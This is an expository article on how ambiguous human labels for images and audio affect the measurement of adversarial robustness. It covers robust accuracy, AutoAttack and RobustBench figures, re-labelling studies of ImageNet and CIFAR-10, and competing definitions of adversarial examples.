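# Ambiguous labels in images and audio, and how to judge adversarial robustness in spite of them

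## What an adversarial example is and where the correct label comes from

An adversarial example is an input that someone has created or chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known examples are photographs. If someone adds a faint pattern to a picture of a cat, people still see the same cat, but a model that had labelled the picture correctly may now answer "dog". *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces the field's interest in small changes partly to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who showed that a change people typically cannot see could change a state-of-the-art image classifier's answer.

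A model is adversarially robust if inputs altered to fool it do not make it answer wrongly. To measure this, researchers attack the model on a set of test items and count the answers that stay correct, which requires a correct label for each item. For a photograph or a recording, the label records what people saw or heard in it. But people sometimes disagree, or change their minds after an attack alters the input, and either can make a model look more or less robust than it is.

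### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers in this field are neural networks, which *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) describes as chains of simple functions with adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that the network's outputs fit a collection of examples, each pairing an input with its desired output.

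Many of the test items come from three collections of labelled pictures. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, such as frog, ship and truck, with 10,000 pictures reserved for testing. ImageNet, in its usual version, contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories, many of them narrow, including more than a hundred breeds of dog.

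A computer stores a CIFAR-10 picture as a list, x, of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255, which are the red, green and blue values of its 1,024 pixels. A perturbation, δ, is a second list of the same length that the attacker adds to the first to produce the attacked input, x + δ. Testers limit the size of δ, so they have to specify how they measure it. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The budget, ε, is the largest distance the test allows, and the norm ball is the set of all inputs within ε of the original.

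The usual CIFAR-10 robustness test uses ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ distance. Testers rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1, so no value can change by more than 8 steps on the original scale of 0 to 255. A green value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once. An ℓ2 budget, commonly 0.5 for CIFAR-10, allows a different set of changes. Changing every value by 8 steps would give an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times that budget, but an attacker could instead change a single value by 127 steps, half its range. A robustness score is therefore hard to interpret without the distance and the budget.

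*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons to limit the attacker. An unlimited attacker could change what the picture shows, which no classifier should withstand. A limit also makes it possible to refute a claim of robustness by experiment. If a model's makers claim robustness up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, a successful attack refutes the claim only if it stays within that distance, though attacks outside it may still be worth knowing about.

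### Robust accuracy and its two estimates

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy asks for more. Take n test pairs (x, y), where y is the ground truth, the label that the test treats as correct for x, and call the classifier f. Then:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of pairs (x, y) with f(x + δ) = y for every δ of size at most ε

An input-label pair counts toward robust accuracy only if the model predicts that label for every point in the norm ball around the input. The ball includes the unperturbed input (δ = 0), so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

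The norm ball contains too many pictures to check this condition on every one. With a budget of 8 steps, each of the 3,072 colour values has up to 17 possible settings, so there can be about 10^3780 pictures around one original. Testers instead search the ball, most often by projected gradient descent. They compute how a small change in each colour value would affect the model's error on label y, move all the values a short step in the direction that raises the error, pull back any value that has left the ball, and repeat.

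If the search finds a perturbation that makes the model answer wrongly, the pair is not robust, but if it finds none, a better search still might. The share of pairs that survive an attack is therefore only an upper estimate of the quantity in the formula. In papers, the estimate is also called "robust accuracy", which in practice means the share of test inputs that a model still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried.

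AutoAttack is the usual attempt to make that attack strong and uniform. It combines four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists as two automated versions of projected gradient descent, a search for the nearest input that changes the model's answer, and the Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. The same paper attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, its variety and its automatic checks that the search has converged. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Francesco Croce, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues set up, runs AutoAttack on the models it lists. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still described AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool.

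A tutorial in RobustBench's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, shows how the estimate of a single model's robust accuracy falls as the search for adversarial examples improves. The model labels 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Under plain projected gradient descent, its robust accuracy is 58%. One component of AutoAttack fools it on 19 of the 46, which lowers the estimate to 54%, and a second component fools it on one more, which lowers it to 52%.

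Even the full set of AutoAttack's attacks can overestimate a model's robustness. Carlini and colleagues describe gradient masking, in which a defence degrades the gradients that attacks use to find harmful perturbations but doesn't remove the perturbations themselves. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, encountered this problem with a classifier whose internal state can jump abruptly, and so added attacks computed on substitute models. RobustBench's developers exclude most designs that make AutoAttack unreliable: models without usable gradients, models that draw random numbers and models that run an optimisation before answering. They also accept attacks tailored to one model as a complement to AutoAttack. An additional attack can lower the measured robustness considerably. One 2021 entry's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% under an additional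 attack.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the model's answer on a given input. Proof methods use conservative bounds on a network's behavior, so they usually fail to certify some inputs that are in fact robust. The share of test inputs with a correct and certified answer is therefore a lower bound on the model's true robust accuracy. For one small network on CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists 32.24% provable accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. The true value lies between these figures, which differ by 40 images in 10,000. However, the network is a weak classifier, with a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

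The leading entries do much better, at least when measured with attacks. The CIFAR-10 figures below come from RobustBench's table as of April 2026, and the ImageNet figures from the project's own list, which Ecosyste.ms dates to March 2025.

| Test | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Top entry, a WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Ordinary model | 94.78% | 0.00% |
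| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Top entry, MIMIR with a Swin-L network | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Ordinary model | 76.52% | 0.00% |

Most of the robust models owe their scores to adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the original label for each attacked picture. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that RobustBench's entries had lower clean accuracy than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The order of the top two robust models on CIFAR-10 depends on the attacks used. Bunzel ranks MeanSparse first, with 75.28% under AutoAttack alone. RobustBench ranks it second, because an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered its score to 73.10%.

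### Where the label comes from

Stronger attacks and tighter proofs improve the estimate of what the model does, which the formula compares with the label y. The formula takes y from the original picture and reuses it for every altered one, which is right only if people would still give each altered picture the label y. Carlini and colleagues state that the usual definition assumes this, meaning that small changes, under the chosen distance, do not alter the true class. They also describe a second measure of robustness, the average size of the smallest perturbation that makes a model err. For untargeted attacks, this measure relies on the same y.

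Annotators decide the label by looking at the picture and choosing or confirming a category. The 3,072 numbers alone don't determine it. By contrast, a malware file is malicious because of what it does when it runs, so an attacker who disguises it has to preserve that behaviour, and a tester can run the disguised file to see whether it still does harm. If a blurry picture might show a cat or a dog, a tester can only ask people to look at it.

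A photographed animal has a definite species, but that fact doesn't help determine the correct label if the picture doesn't show it. The classifier receives only the pixels, and the attacker changes only the pixels. The problem is sharper with sound. Gilmer and colleagues discuss hidden voice commands, which are noises that people cannot understand but that voice assistants interpret as instructions. A device that transcribes exactly the words the attacker intended is still wrong if the correct label is what listeners hear.

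Theorists sometimes assume a labelling oracle, an idealised labeller that gives the correct label for any input or says that it has none. In practice the oracle is a panel of people, which causes two problems for the formula. First, a perturbation may change what people see. If it makes a smudged cat look like a dog to most viewers, the formula still treats "cat" as correct, so a model that answers "dog" is marked wrong even though it agrees with them. Second, the original may already be an ambiguous input, one on which careful people disagree or decline to choose. Then y is only the most popular answer, or one annotator's answer, and a model can be marked wrong before any attack. This differs from simple mislabelling, where a careful second look would settle the matter. Researchers have measured how often people disagree about ordinary photographs, and they have proposed competing formal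 definitions of an adversarial example that treat the altered picture's label differently.

The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench's leaderboard mislabels 632 of the 10,000 test pictures before any attack and another 1,997 under attack. A reasonable viewer might agree with the model's answer in some of those 2,629 failures, but the leaderboard doesn't record how people label the attacked pictures. It also doesn't show how many of the 7,371 successes are pictures that people would label differently after some change within the norm ball.

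### What the test is for

How much a disputed label matters depends on why somebody runs the test. Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons: to defend a system against a real attacker, to find out how an algorithm behaves at its worst, and to measure progress towards human abilities.

The label a defender cares about depends on the attacker's goal. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get it past an automated copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with obvious changes as long as they can follow the fight. Someone who posts a compromising photograph to harass a person needs the victim to remain recognisable, but the change can be visible. In such cases the tester can ask people whether the content is still there. That is often easier to settle than which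 of a thousand ImageNet categories an image belongs to, and disagreement over a dog's exact breed would be irrelevant. But disagreement is a problem when the defender's own rule is vague. If moderators disagree about whether an unaltered image is indecent, a filter that lets it through has not clearly failed, and an attacker's small change to that image is little evidence about the filter's robustness.

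Gilmer and colleagues go further and call the standard small-perturbation tests mostly "toy games" with no specific security concern behind them. Carlini and colleagues accept that these tests match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails them will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Passing them does not show that a model will withstand such attackers. The argument holds only for genuine failures. If the attack has changed the picture so that its label is no longer correct, the model's "failure" is not evidence of how it would handle a real attack.

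Someone who wants worst-case reliability may use attacks to find rare errors, even with no attacker in mind. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure, but a deliberate search may find one. Searching for rare failures also makes the test sensitive to bad labels. Suppose people would change their label on 1% of the pictures in one norm ball. If the score were an average over random perturbations, a model that agrees with people would lose at most 1% of the credit for that item. Under the robust-accuracy formula it loses all the credit, because one answer other than y is enough. An attacker's program searches for such answers and can't distinguish a model's mistake from a change in what the picture shows.

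The comparison with human ability depends most directly on how people answer. Carlini and colleagues call the gap in robustness between humans and machines "astonishingly large", since an attack can reduce a model that beats people on clean images to random guessing. The size of the gap depends on what people score on the same attacked inputs. Treating y as correct throughout the norm ball assumes, without a test, that people would score perfectly, yet Carlini and colleagues note that people under time pressure seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples. When annotators disagree about an input, people cannot reach 100% agreement with y either. A comparison like the one in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) therefore needs people's actual answers, including those that differ from y.

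## How much people disagree about the labels of ordinary photographs

A robustness test usually uses the dataset's original labels, so a tester has to find out how much people agree on those labels before attacking a model. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet give each picture only one label. Since 2019, several research groups have shown the same pictures to new annotators. They found that about a fifth of ImageNet pictures, and perhaps more, have more than one valid label.

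### How ImageNet's pictures got their labels

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, trace much of the doubt to how ImageNet's makers collected the pictures. They took category names from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and typed them into search engines. Each picture's search term became its proposed label. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then saw a grid of pictures with a description of one category, and ticked every picture that contained an object in that category. ImageNet's makers kept the pictures that a convincing majority had ticked.

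The workers never chose between categories and didn't know what the others were. Someone looking for a Lhasa apso, a long-haired Tibetan dog, might tick a similar dog without knowing that ImageNet had a separate category for it. There are 24 categories for terriers alone. If the search engine returned the wrong breed, the workers were unlikely to catch it.

### Why people disagree

Many ImageNet pictures show several things at once. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a picture labelled "hammer" that also shows a screwdriver and a power drill, and fits the category "carpenter's kit". In a sample of 10,000 pictures, Tsipras and colleagues found 2,156 with objects from at least two categories. In 650 of these, most annotators thought the main object was not the labelled one. The label might be "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, when viewers first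 notice the military uniform. If an attack changes a model's answer from "hammer" to "screwdriver", the usual test counts this as a success for the attacker, although both answers are right.

Category names can also overlap. ImageNet has separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses" and for "laptop" and "notebook", and an assault rifle is also a rifle. Looking more closely at the picture won't settle which of these labels is right. The title of *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) comes from a picture of an unbaked bagel that ImageNet labels "dough" and a model labelled "bagel".

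Sometimes the picture contains too little information. One model called a car a taxi, and the only obvious clue was that the car was yellow. Vasudevan and colleagues accepted "taxi cab" after they identified the city from a landmark bridge in the background and found the same car model and licence-plate design in photographs of that city's taxis. Few viewers would have done this research. In other cases, annotators lack the knowledge to use the information in the picture, as when they have to tell a kuvasz from a Great Pyrenees, a similar dog breed.

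Finally, some labels are simply wrong. ImageNet labels one school bus "passenger car" and a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly, "bee". A tester can correct these labels, but in the other cases has to accept several answers or leave the picture out.

### Fifty answers per picture

CIFAR-10 avoids many of these problems because its ten categories are broad and distinct, but its pictures are tiny. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, chose it partly because low resolution makes people's answers vary. They recruited 2,571 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person classified 200 pictures, 20 from each category, by clicking one of ten labels arranged around the picture. The researchers asked them to be quick and accurate but set no time limit. An obvious picture appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers dropped 14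 people who scored below 75% on these. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 answers from the remaining 2,557 people, with between 47 and 63 for each of the 10,000 test pictures.

CIFAR-10H gives each picture a label distribution, the share of annotators who chose each label. Peterson and colleagues found that most of the uncertainty is in about 30% of the pictures.

To see how votes become a distribution, suppose that 50 people label a blurry animal. Thirty-five answer "cat", ten "dog" and five "deer". The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the majority label is "cat". Entropy sums up the spread in one number:

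H = −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.16 bits

Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 3.32 bits when the votes fall evenly on all ten labels. Ten people voting 7, 2 and 1 would give the same shares and entropy, but with much less certainty. The table below assumes that 70%, 20% and 10% are the true shares among everyone who might have taken part.

| | 10 annotators | 50 annotators |
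|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the "cat" share | 14.5 points | 6.5 points |
| 95% interval if 70% of the panel answer "cat" | 40% to 89% | 56% to 81% |
| Chance that nobody answers "deer" | 35% | 0.5% |
| Average measured entropy (true value 1.16 bits) | 0.99 bits | 1.13 bits |

With ten annotators, a tester can't rule out that fewer than half of all viewers would say "cat". Small panels also miss rare answers, so they make pictures look clearer than they are. If 55% of all viewers would say "cat" and 45% would say "dog", even a panel of 50 would give "dog" more votes about 20% of the time, compared with 26% for a panel of ten.

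Large panels overstate ambiguity if the tester counts every picture with a dissenting vote as ambiguous. If people click the wrong button 1% of the time, a panel of ten has about a 10% chance of casting at least one wrong vote on a clear picture, and a panel of 51 has about a 40% chance. The share of pictures with any disagreement is therefore a poor way to compare studies with different panel sizes. The entropy of the votes and the majority's share are less sensitive to a stray click.

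### What the ImageNet re-labelling studies found

Nobody can keep 1,000 categories in mind while looking at a picture, so researchers re-labelling ImageNet used models to draw up shortlists. Beyer and colleagues began with 19 models and had five experts label 256 pictures. They then picked the six models whose combined suggestions covered 97.1% of the labels the experts had accepted. If the models all agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without asking anyone, which left 24,889 of the 50,000 validation pictures to check. Five people judged each shortlist, answering "yes" if they were 95% sure the object was there, "no" if they were 95% sure it wasn't, and "maybe" otherwise.

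The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The researchers discarded the other 3,163 pictures, which had no label. Of the pictures that people had re-annotated, about 29% contained several objects or belonged to categories with duplicate names. Beyer and colleagues also graded the original labels against the new ones, as they would a model's answers. The original labels scored 90.02%, slightly lower than two models from 2020.

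Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, used a few trained labellers instead of a crowd. Over a year, the labellers annotated 40,000 pictures from ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a later test set built in a similar way. For 20,000 ImageNet validation pictures, a panel of three reviewed every distinct answer from 70 models, and about 20% of the pictures had more than one valid label. Five people then took the full 1,000-category test, and only the latest models of 2020 matched the best of the five.

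Two years later, Vasudevan and colleagues returned to those 20,000 pictures with a stronger model. It scored 96.3% when any valid label counted as correct, which left 676 apparent mistakes. Five reviewers examined them all, discussed their disagreements, and marked any tie "unclear". They concluded that 298 of the 676, or 44%, were not clear mistakes, because the model's answer was right or at least arguable, or the original label was at fault. That raised the score to 97.9%. The reviewers judged about 41% of the remaining 378 mistakes obvious to anyone who understood the categories.

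People labelled living things less accurately than objects. On a subset of 1,000 pictures, the best labeller from the 2020 study scored 99.0% on objects and 95.4% on organisms, judged by the revised labels. The better of the two models that Vasudevan and colleagues tested scored 98.8% on objects and 98.4% on organisms.

Some ImageNet pictures were also labelled twice by accident. Vasudevan and colleagues found exact copies of 797 validation pictures in the training set, and every copy had a different label from the original. They had multiple labels for 320 of these pictures, which had 331 copies in the training set. For 219 of those copies (66%), the training label was also valid. The duplicates don't show how often labelling a picture twice produced different labels, because ImageNet's makers seem to have removed copies with matching labels.

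### Wrong labels and ambiguous pictures

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 5.83% of ImageNet's validation labels and 0.54% of CIFAR-10's test labels are errors. But they define an error broadly enough to include many ambiguous pictures.

They began with a program that compares a model's predictions with the given labels and flags suspicious pairs. It flagged 5,440 ImageNet pictures. Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each one and answered whether they saw the given label, the model's alternative, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted an error whenever fewer than three workers chose the given label alone. That produced 2,916 "errors", which fall into four groups:

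| Workers' verdict | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the alternative label | 1,428 | 18 |
| Majority for neither label | 293 | 4 |
| Majority for both labels | 597 | 0 |
| No majority | 598 | 32 |

Only the first two groups are clear mistakes, and together they make up 3.4% of ImageNet's validation pictures and 0.2% of CIFAR-10's test pictures. In the third group the original label is correct but incomplete, and in the fourth the workers couldn't agree. On CIFAR-10, the fourth group is larger than the other three combined.

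The program missed many doubtful labels. Experts found problems with 16% of a sample of ImageNet pictures that it had not flagged, and Northcutt and colleagues raised their overall estimate to nearly 20%. Here too, most of the new cases are pictures that show both the given label and the alternative, which made up 9.1% of the unflagged sample. Weighting the experts' verdicts by the number of flagged and unflagged pictures suggests that roughly 9% of the validation labels are wrong and that a similar share of pictures show both labels.

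Wrong labels explain little of the error measured in robustness tests on CIFAR-10. RobustBench's top model misclassifies 632 unaltered pictures. Even if these included all 54 pictures whose flagged labels the workers confirmed as wrong, those would make up less than a tenth of the total. Unflagged label errors could raise that share somewhat.

Models can also learn which of several valid labels a dataset tends to use. Most pictures in ImageNet's "desktop computer" category also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the valid labels would match the original one about 30% of the time in this category. Two of the models they tested matched it 71% of the time, apparently because they had learned which label ImageNet tends to use. That knowledge is of little use outside the test.

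Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 models only on the pictures with corrected labels. NASNet fell from first by the original labels to 29th by the corrected ones, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Part of this reversal may come from how they selected the pictures. The alternative labels came from a ResNet-50, so networks that tend to agree with it had an advantage. Across the whole test set, correcting the labels barely changed the ranking.

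### How the question changes the answer

The amount of disagreement also depends on what the annotators have to do. Tsipras and colleagues tested this. In their first round, nine annotators judged labels one at a time, as ImageNet's original workers had. For nearly 40% of the pictures, they accepted another label at least as often as the original one. They sometimes accepted as many as ten labels for a picture in which people saw only one object. In the second round, new annotators accepted far fewer labels when they saw the likely ones side by side and chose one for each object.

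Asking annotators about a single label therefore makes too many labels look valid and hides doubts about the original one. When annotators could choose from a set of labels that always included ImageNet's, their label for the main object matched ImageNet's on only about 80% of the pictures.

Annotators working from a shortlist can't accept a label that no model suggested. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed 676 apparent mistakes by a model, and 221 of them were answers that no earlier model had given for that picture. The reviewers judged the model correct on 140 of these. If the models repeat an error in the original label, nobody looks at the picture.

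A "can't tell" option matters most for blurry pictures. CIFAR-10H's annotators had to choose one of the ten labels. If two-fifths of them saw only a brown smudge and split their guesses evenly between "cat" and "dog", their votes would look the same as votes from people who had clearly seen one or the other. The tester would know that people disagreed, but wouldn't know that many of them were guessing.

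For *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) showed handwritten digits to 480 people, about six per picture, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. The researchers counted "unsure" answers in two ways, as equal to a "yes" and as half of one. If one person answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9, the first rule gives each digit half of that person's vote, and the second gives the 4 two-thirds.

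Later users of a dataset must also decide how to score unclear answers. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) follows the 2020 study's advice to discard problematic pictures and count a model's answer as correct if the reviewers marked it "unclear". A tester who counted "unclear" as wrong would report a lower score from the same reviews.

Answers also depend on who gives them and how long they spend. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), two people who had trained on the categories labelled pictures. One made errors on 5.1% of 1,500 pictures and the other on 12.0% of 258. Northcutt and colleagues compared crowd workers, who spent about 5 seconds on a picture, with experts, who spent 67 seconds. On the same flagged pictures, the workers and experts rejected the original label about equally often (42.2% and 41.4%), but the workers preferred the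 model's alternative more often (24.7% and 17.7%). The experts more often answered "neither", perhaps because they knew of a better label that wasn't among the choices.

Experts also disagree. Those who worked with Northcutt and colleagues initially agreed on 77% of the pictures and reached a consensus on the rest by discussing them. Discussion helps find wrong labels, because one person may notice something the others missed. It is less suitable for measuring what ordinary viewers see, because it removes the disagreement the tester is trying to measure.

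| Study | People per picture | What they chose from | How they could express doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues | About 51 | All ten labels, one answer | No way |
| Beyer and colleagues | 5 | Up to eight labels at a time | "Maybe" |
| Tsipras and colleagues, first round | 9 | One label at a time | No way |
| Tsipras and colleagues, second round | 9 | Shortlist, one label per object | No way |
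| Northcutt and colleagues | 5 | Given label and one alternative | "Both" or "neither" |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | 5, with discussion | The model's answer and the known labels | "Unclear" |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | About 6 | Every digit in turn | "Unsure" |

### Noise to remove or information to keep

An older approach treats disagreement as noise, on the assumption that each item has one true answer and annotators sometimes miss it. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the true answers and each annotator's error rate together. It starts with a guess at the answers, measures how often each annotator departs from them, re-estimates the answers with more weight on the reliable annotators, and repeats. Beyer and colleagues used this method to combine their five judgements per label. Simple majority voting did worse. The experts agreed with 90.8% of the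 labels chosen this way, but 28% of the experts' labels were missed.

Other researchers regard disagreement as information about the item. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) traces this view through studies of language. Barbara Plank and colleagues found in 2014 that annotators who assign words to parts of speech disagree in systematic ways that make linguistic sense. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found in 2019 that, even with more context, people still disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. Plank argued in a 2022 position paper that researchers should keep such variation at every stage, from collecting data to evaluating models.

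Each view fits some of the pictures described above. Averaging people's labels is right for stray clicks and for a school bus labelled "passenger car". It is harmful when half the viewers see a cat and half see a dog, because the majority label then depends on who happened to take part.

Peterson and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10H's label distributions, also called soft labels, instead of single labels. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 pictures, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of pictures much less similar to the training pictures. Networks trained on each picture's own distribution predicted people's answers on new pictures better than networks trained on the average distribution for the picture's category. The effect on adversarial robustness was small. Under a weak one-step attack, accuracy improved for five of eight networks. Under projected gradient descent,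 accuracy fell to 1%, compared with 0% for networks trained on single labels.

These gains could have come from the disagreement itself or from better majority labels, since collecting new votes also corrects old mistakes. To find out, Pavlovic and colleagues trained some networks on the new majority labels alone. Their test pictures came from MNIST, with extra weight on the difficult ones. On the pictures that divided the annotators, a small network scored 73.9% after training on the original labels, 73.7% with the new majority labels and 77.2% with the full distribution of votes. The distributions therefore helped beyond correcting labels, but this group had only about 180 test pictures, so the gain amounts to roughly six pictures. The researchers see more value in improved calibration, where the network's stated probabilities come closer to the shares of people who gave each answer.

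Kang and Mussmann use disagreement in scoring. For a yes-or-no question, they weight each item by how clearly the annotators agreed:

weight = |ln((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))|

A 10–0 vote gives a weight of 2.40 and a 6–4 vote gives 0.34, so an error on the unanimous item counts about seven times as much. A 5–5 vote gives a weight of zero. The score is the total weight of the items the model got wrong, divided by the total weight of all items. One classifier for toxic comments had an ordinary error rate of 5.3% but a weighted rate of 1.8%, because most of its errors were on comments that annotators disagreed about. For a model detecting injuries in photographs of turkeys, weighting lowered the error rate from 6.7% to 4.2%. Using the same weights in training gave no consistent benefit.

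The weights also depend on the size of the panel. Five unanimous votes give a weight of 1.79 and 50 give 3.93, so when panel sizes vary, one of two equally clear pictures can count for more only because more people voted on it.

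## Choosing a definition of an adversarial example

Once a tester has labels, they have to decide what counts as a wrong answer to an altered picture. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that researchers have no universally agreed definition. They all test whether an attack makes the model answer wrongly, but they differ in what they compare its answer with. For pictures near the border between two categories, the choice of comparison can change which of two models counts as robust.

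### Three possible comparisons

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the existing definitions into three kinds, according to what the tester compares with f(x′), the model's answer to the attacked input x′. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) uses other names for two of them.

| The tester compares f(x′) with | Diochnos and colleagues' name | Gourdeau and colleagues' name |
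|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the original | Prediction change | None |
| The correct label of the original | Corrupted instance | Constant in the ball |
| The correct label of the attacked input | Error region | Exact in the ball |

Comparing the model's prediction on the perturbed input with its prediction on the original requires no labels, but a model that calls a cat "dog" throughout the norm ball would pass. The three comparisons agree if the model labels the original correctly and the correct label is the same throughout the norm ball.

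When the correct label can change, the definitions may disagree widely. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs made of on-off values, and rules that answer "yes" only if certain values are all on. Suppose the correct rule requires 4 particular values to be on, but a model has learned to require those 4 and 96 others. In a random input, about half of the model's 100 values are off, so an attacker has to flip 50 on average to change its answer. Making the answer wrong needs only two flips on average, because the attacker can switch on whichever of the 4 values are off. The correct answer becomes "yes" while the model still answers "no". A definition that compares the model's answer with the original input's correct label misses this weakness. It gives an average of 47 flips, slightly below 50 only because the model is already wrong on one input in sixteen.

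### Four definitions in symbols

The definitions below use three symbols. O(x′) is the labelling oracle's answer for x′, or ⊥ if x′ has no correct label. M(x′) is the label that the largest share of people would choose for x′. r(x) is the distance from x to the nearest point where the best possible classifier gives a different answer.

| Definition | The model fails on the test pair (x, y) if |
|---|---|
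| Fixed label | f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in the norm ball |
| Oracle | O(x′) ≠ ⊥ and f(x′) ≠ O(x′) for some x′ in the norm ball |
| Majority label | f(x′) ≠ M(x′) for some x′ in the norm ball |
| Adaptive | f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ closer to x than r(x) |

Robust accuracy uses the fixed-label definition. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) describes robust accuracy as a measure of stability rather than correctness.

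The oracle definition follows Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They want a model to agree with the oracle on every input that has a label, including inputs that would never occur naturally. In their experiments on handwritten digits, a panel of people stood in for the oracle, and a new label counted only if 70% of the panel agreed on it. If a tester applied their shorter formula, f(x′) ≠ O(x′), literally, every unreadable scribble would count as an adversarial example, because the oracle outputs ⊥ for it and a model that has to pick a digit never does. The table therefore exempts inputs without a label.

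*SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) also includes ⊥ among the possible true labels. Its basic definition has no norm-ball constraint, so any input that someone crafted to cause a wrong answer counts, whether or not it started as an ordinary picture.

A model fails the oracle definition if it changes its answer when people would keep theirs, which is the failure that standard attacks search for. It also fails if it keeps its answer when people would change theirs. An input that causes this second failure is called an invariance example, and the model's answer to it is correct under the fixed-label definition.

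The majority-label definition also judges x′ by its own label, but every input has a majority label unless the vote is tied. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) uses a narrower version, in which x′ is an adversarial example only if the model predicts a label other than y while y is still the most probable label. If another label has become more probable, the attacker has changed the picture's true class and the attempt doesn't count. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) applies the same restriction with human vision as the reference, while Muthukumar and colleagues and Petersen and Zech use a true labelling function. This "kept-label" rule keeps unfair failures from counting against a model, but it ignores every invariance example.

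Stutz and colleagues define the true label as the most probable one under the distribution that produced the data. This works for the realistic variations they study, such as a handwritten 8 that loses its tail. But they found that most attacked pictures lie outside the set of realistic images, where the distribution doesn't define label probabilities. Petersen and Zech make a similar point about a photograph of a panda covered in faint noise. It is no longer an ordinary photograph, but people still call it a panda, so the definition of the true label has to cover it.

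*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) proposes the adaptive definition. It uses the Bayes classifier as its reference, an ideal classifier that always picks the most probable label for an input, based on the true label probabilities. Its label can still differ from an individual annotator's, but no classifier has a lower error rate. A model has to keep its label constant around an input only as far as the Bayes classifier does. There is no fixed perturbation budget, so the model has to withstand large changes to a picture deep inside its category but only small changes to a borderline one.

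### One test item and two models

In this example, pictures along a line gradually change from a cat into a dog. Up to position 4, everyone says "cat". Between positions 4 and 6, the share of people who say "cat" at position x is (6 − x)/2, which falls from 100% to 0%, and everyone else says "dog". The test item, labeled "cat", is at 4.5, where 75% of people say "cat". The budget is ε = 1, so the norm ball runs from 3.5 to 5.5. Model A answers "cat" below 5.2 and "dog" from there on. Model B switches at 5.6.

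| Definition | Required answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed label | "Cat" from 3.5 to 5.5 | Fails | Passes |
| Oracle, 70% agreement | "Cat" up to 4.6, either answer from 4.6 to 5.4, "dog" from 5.4 to 5.5 | Passes | Fails |
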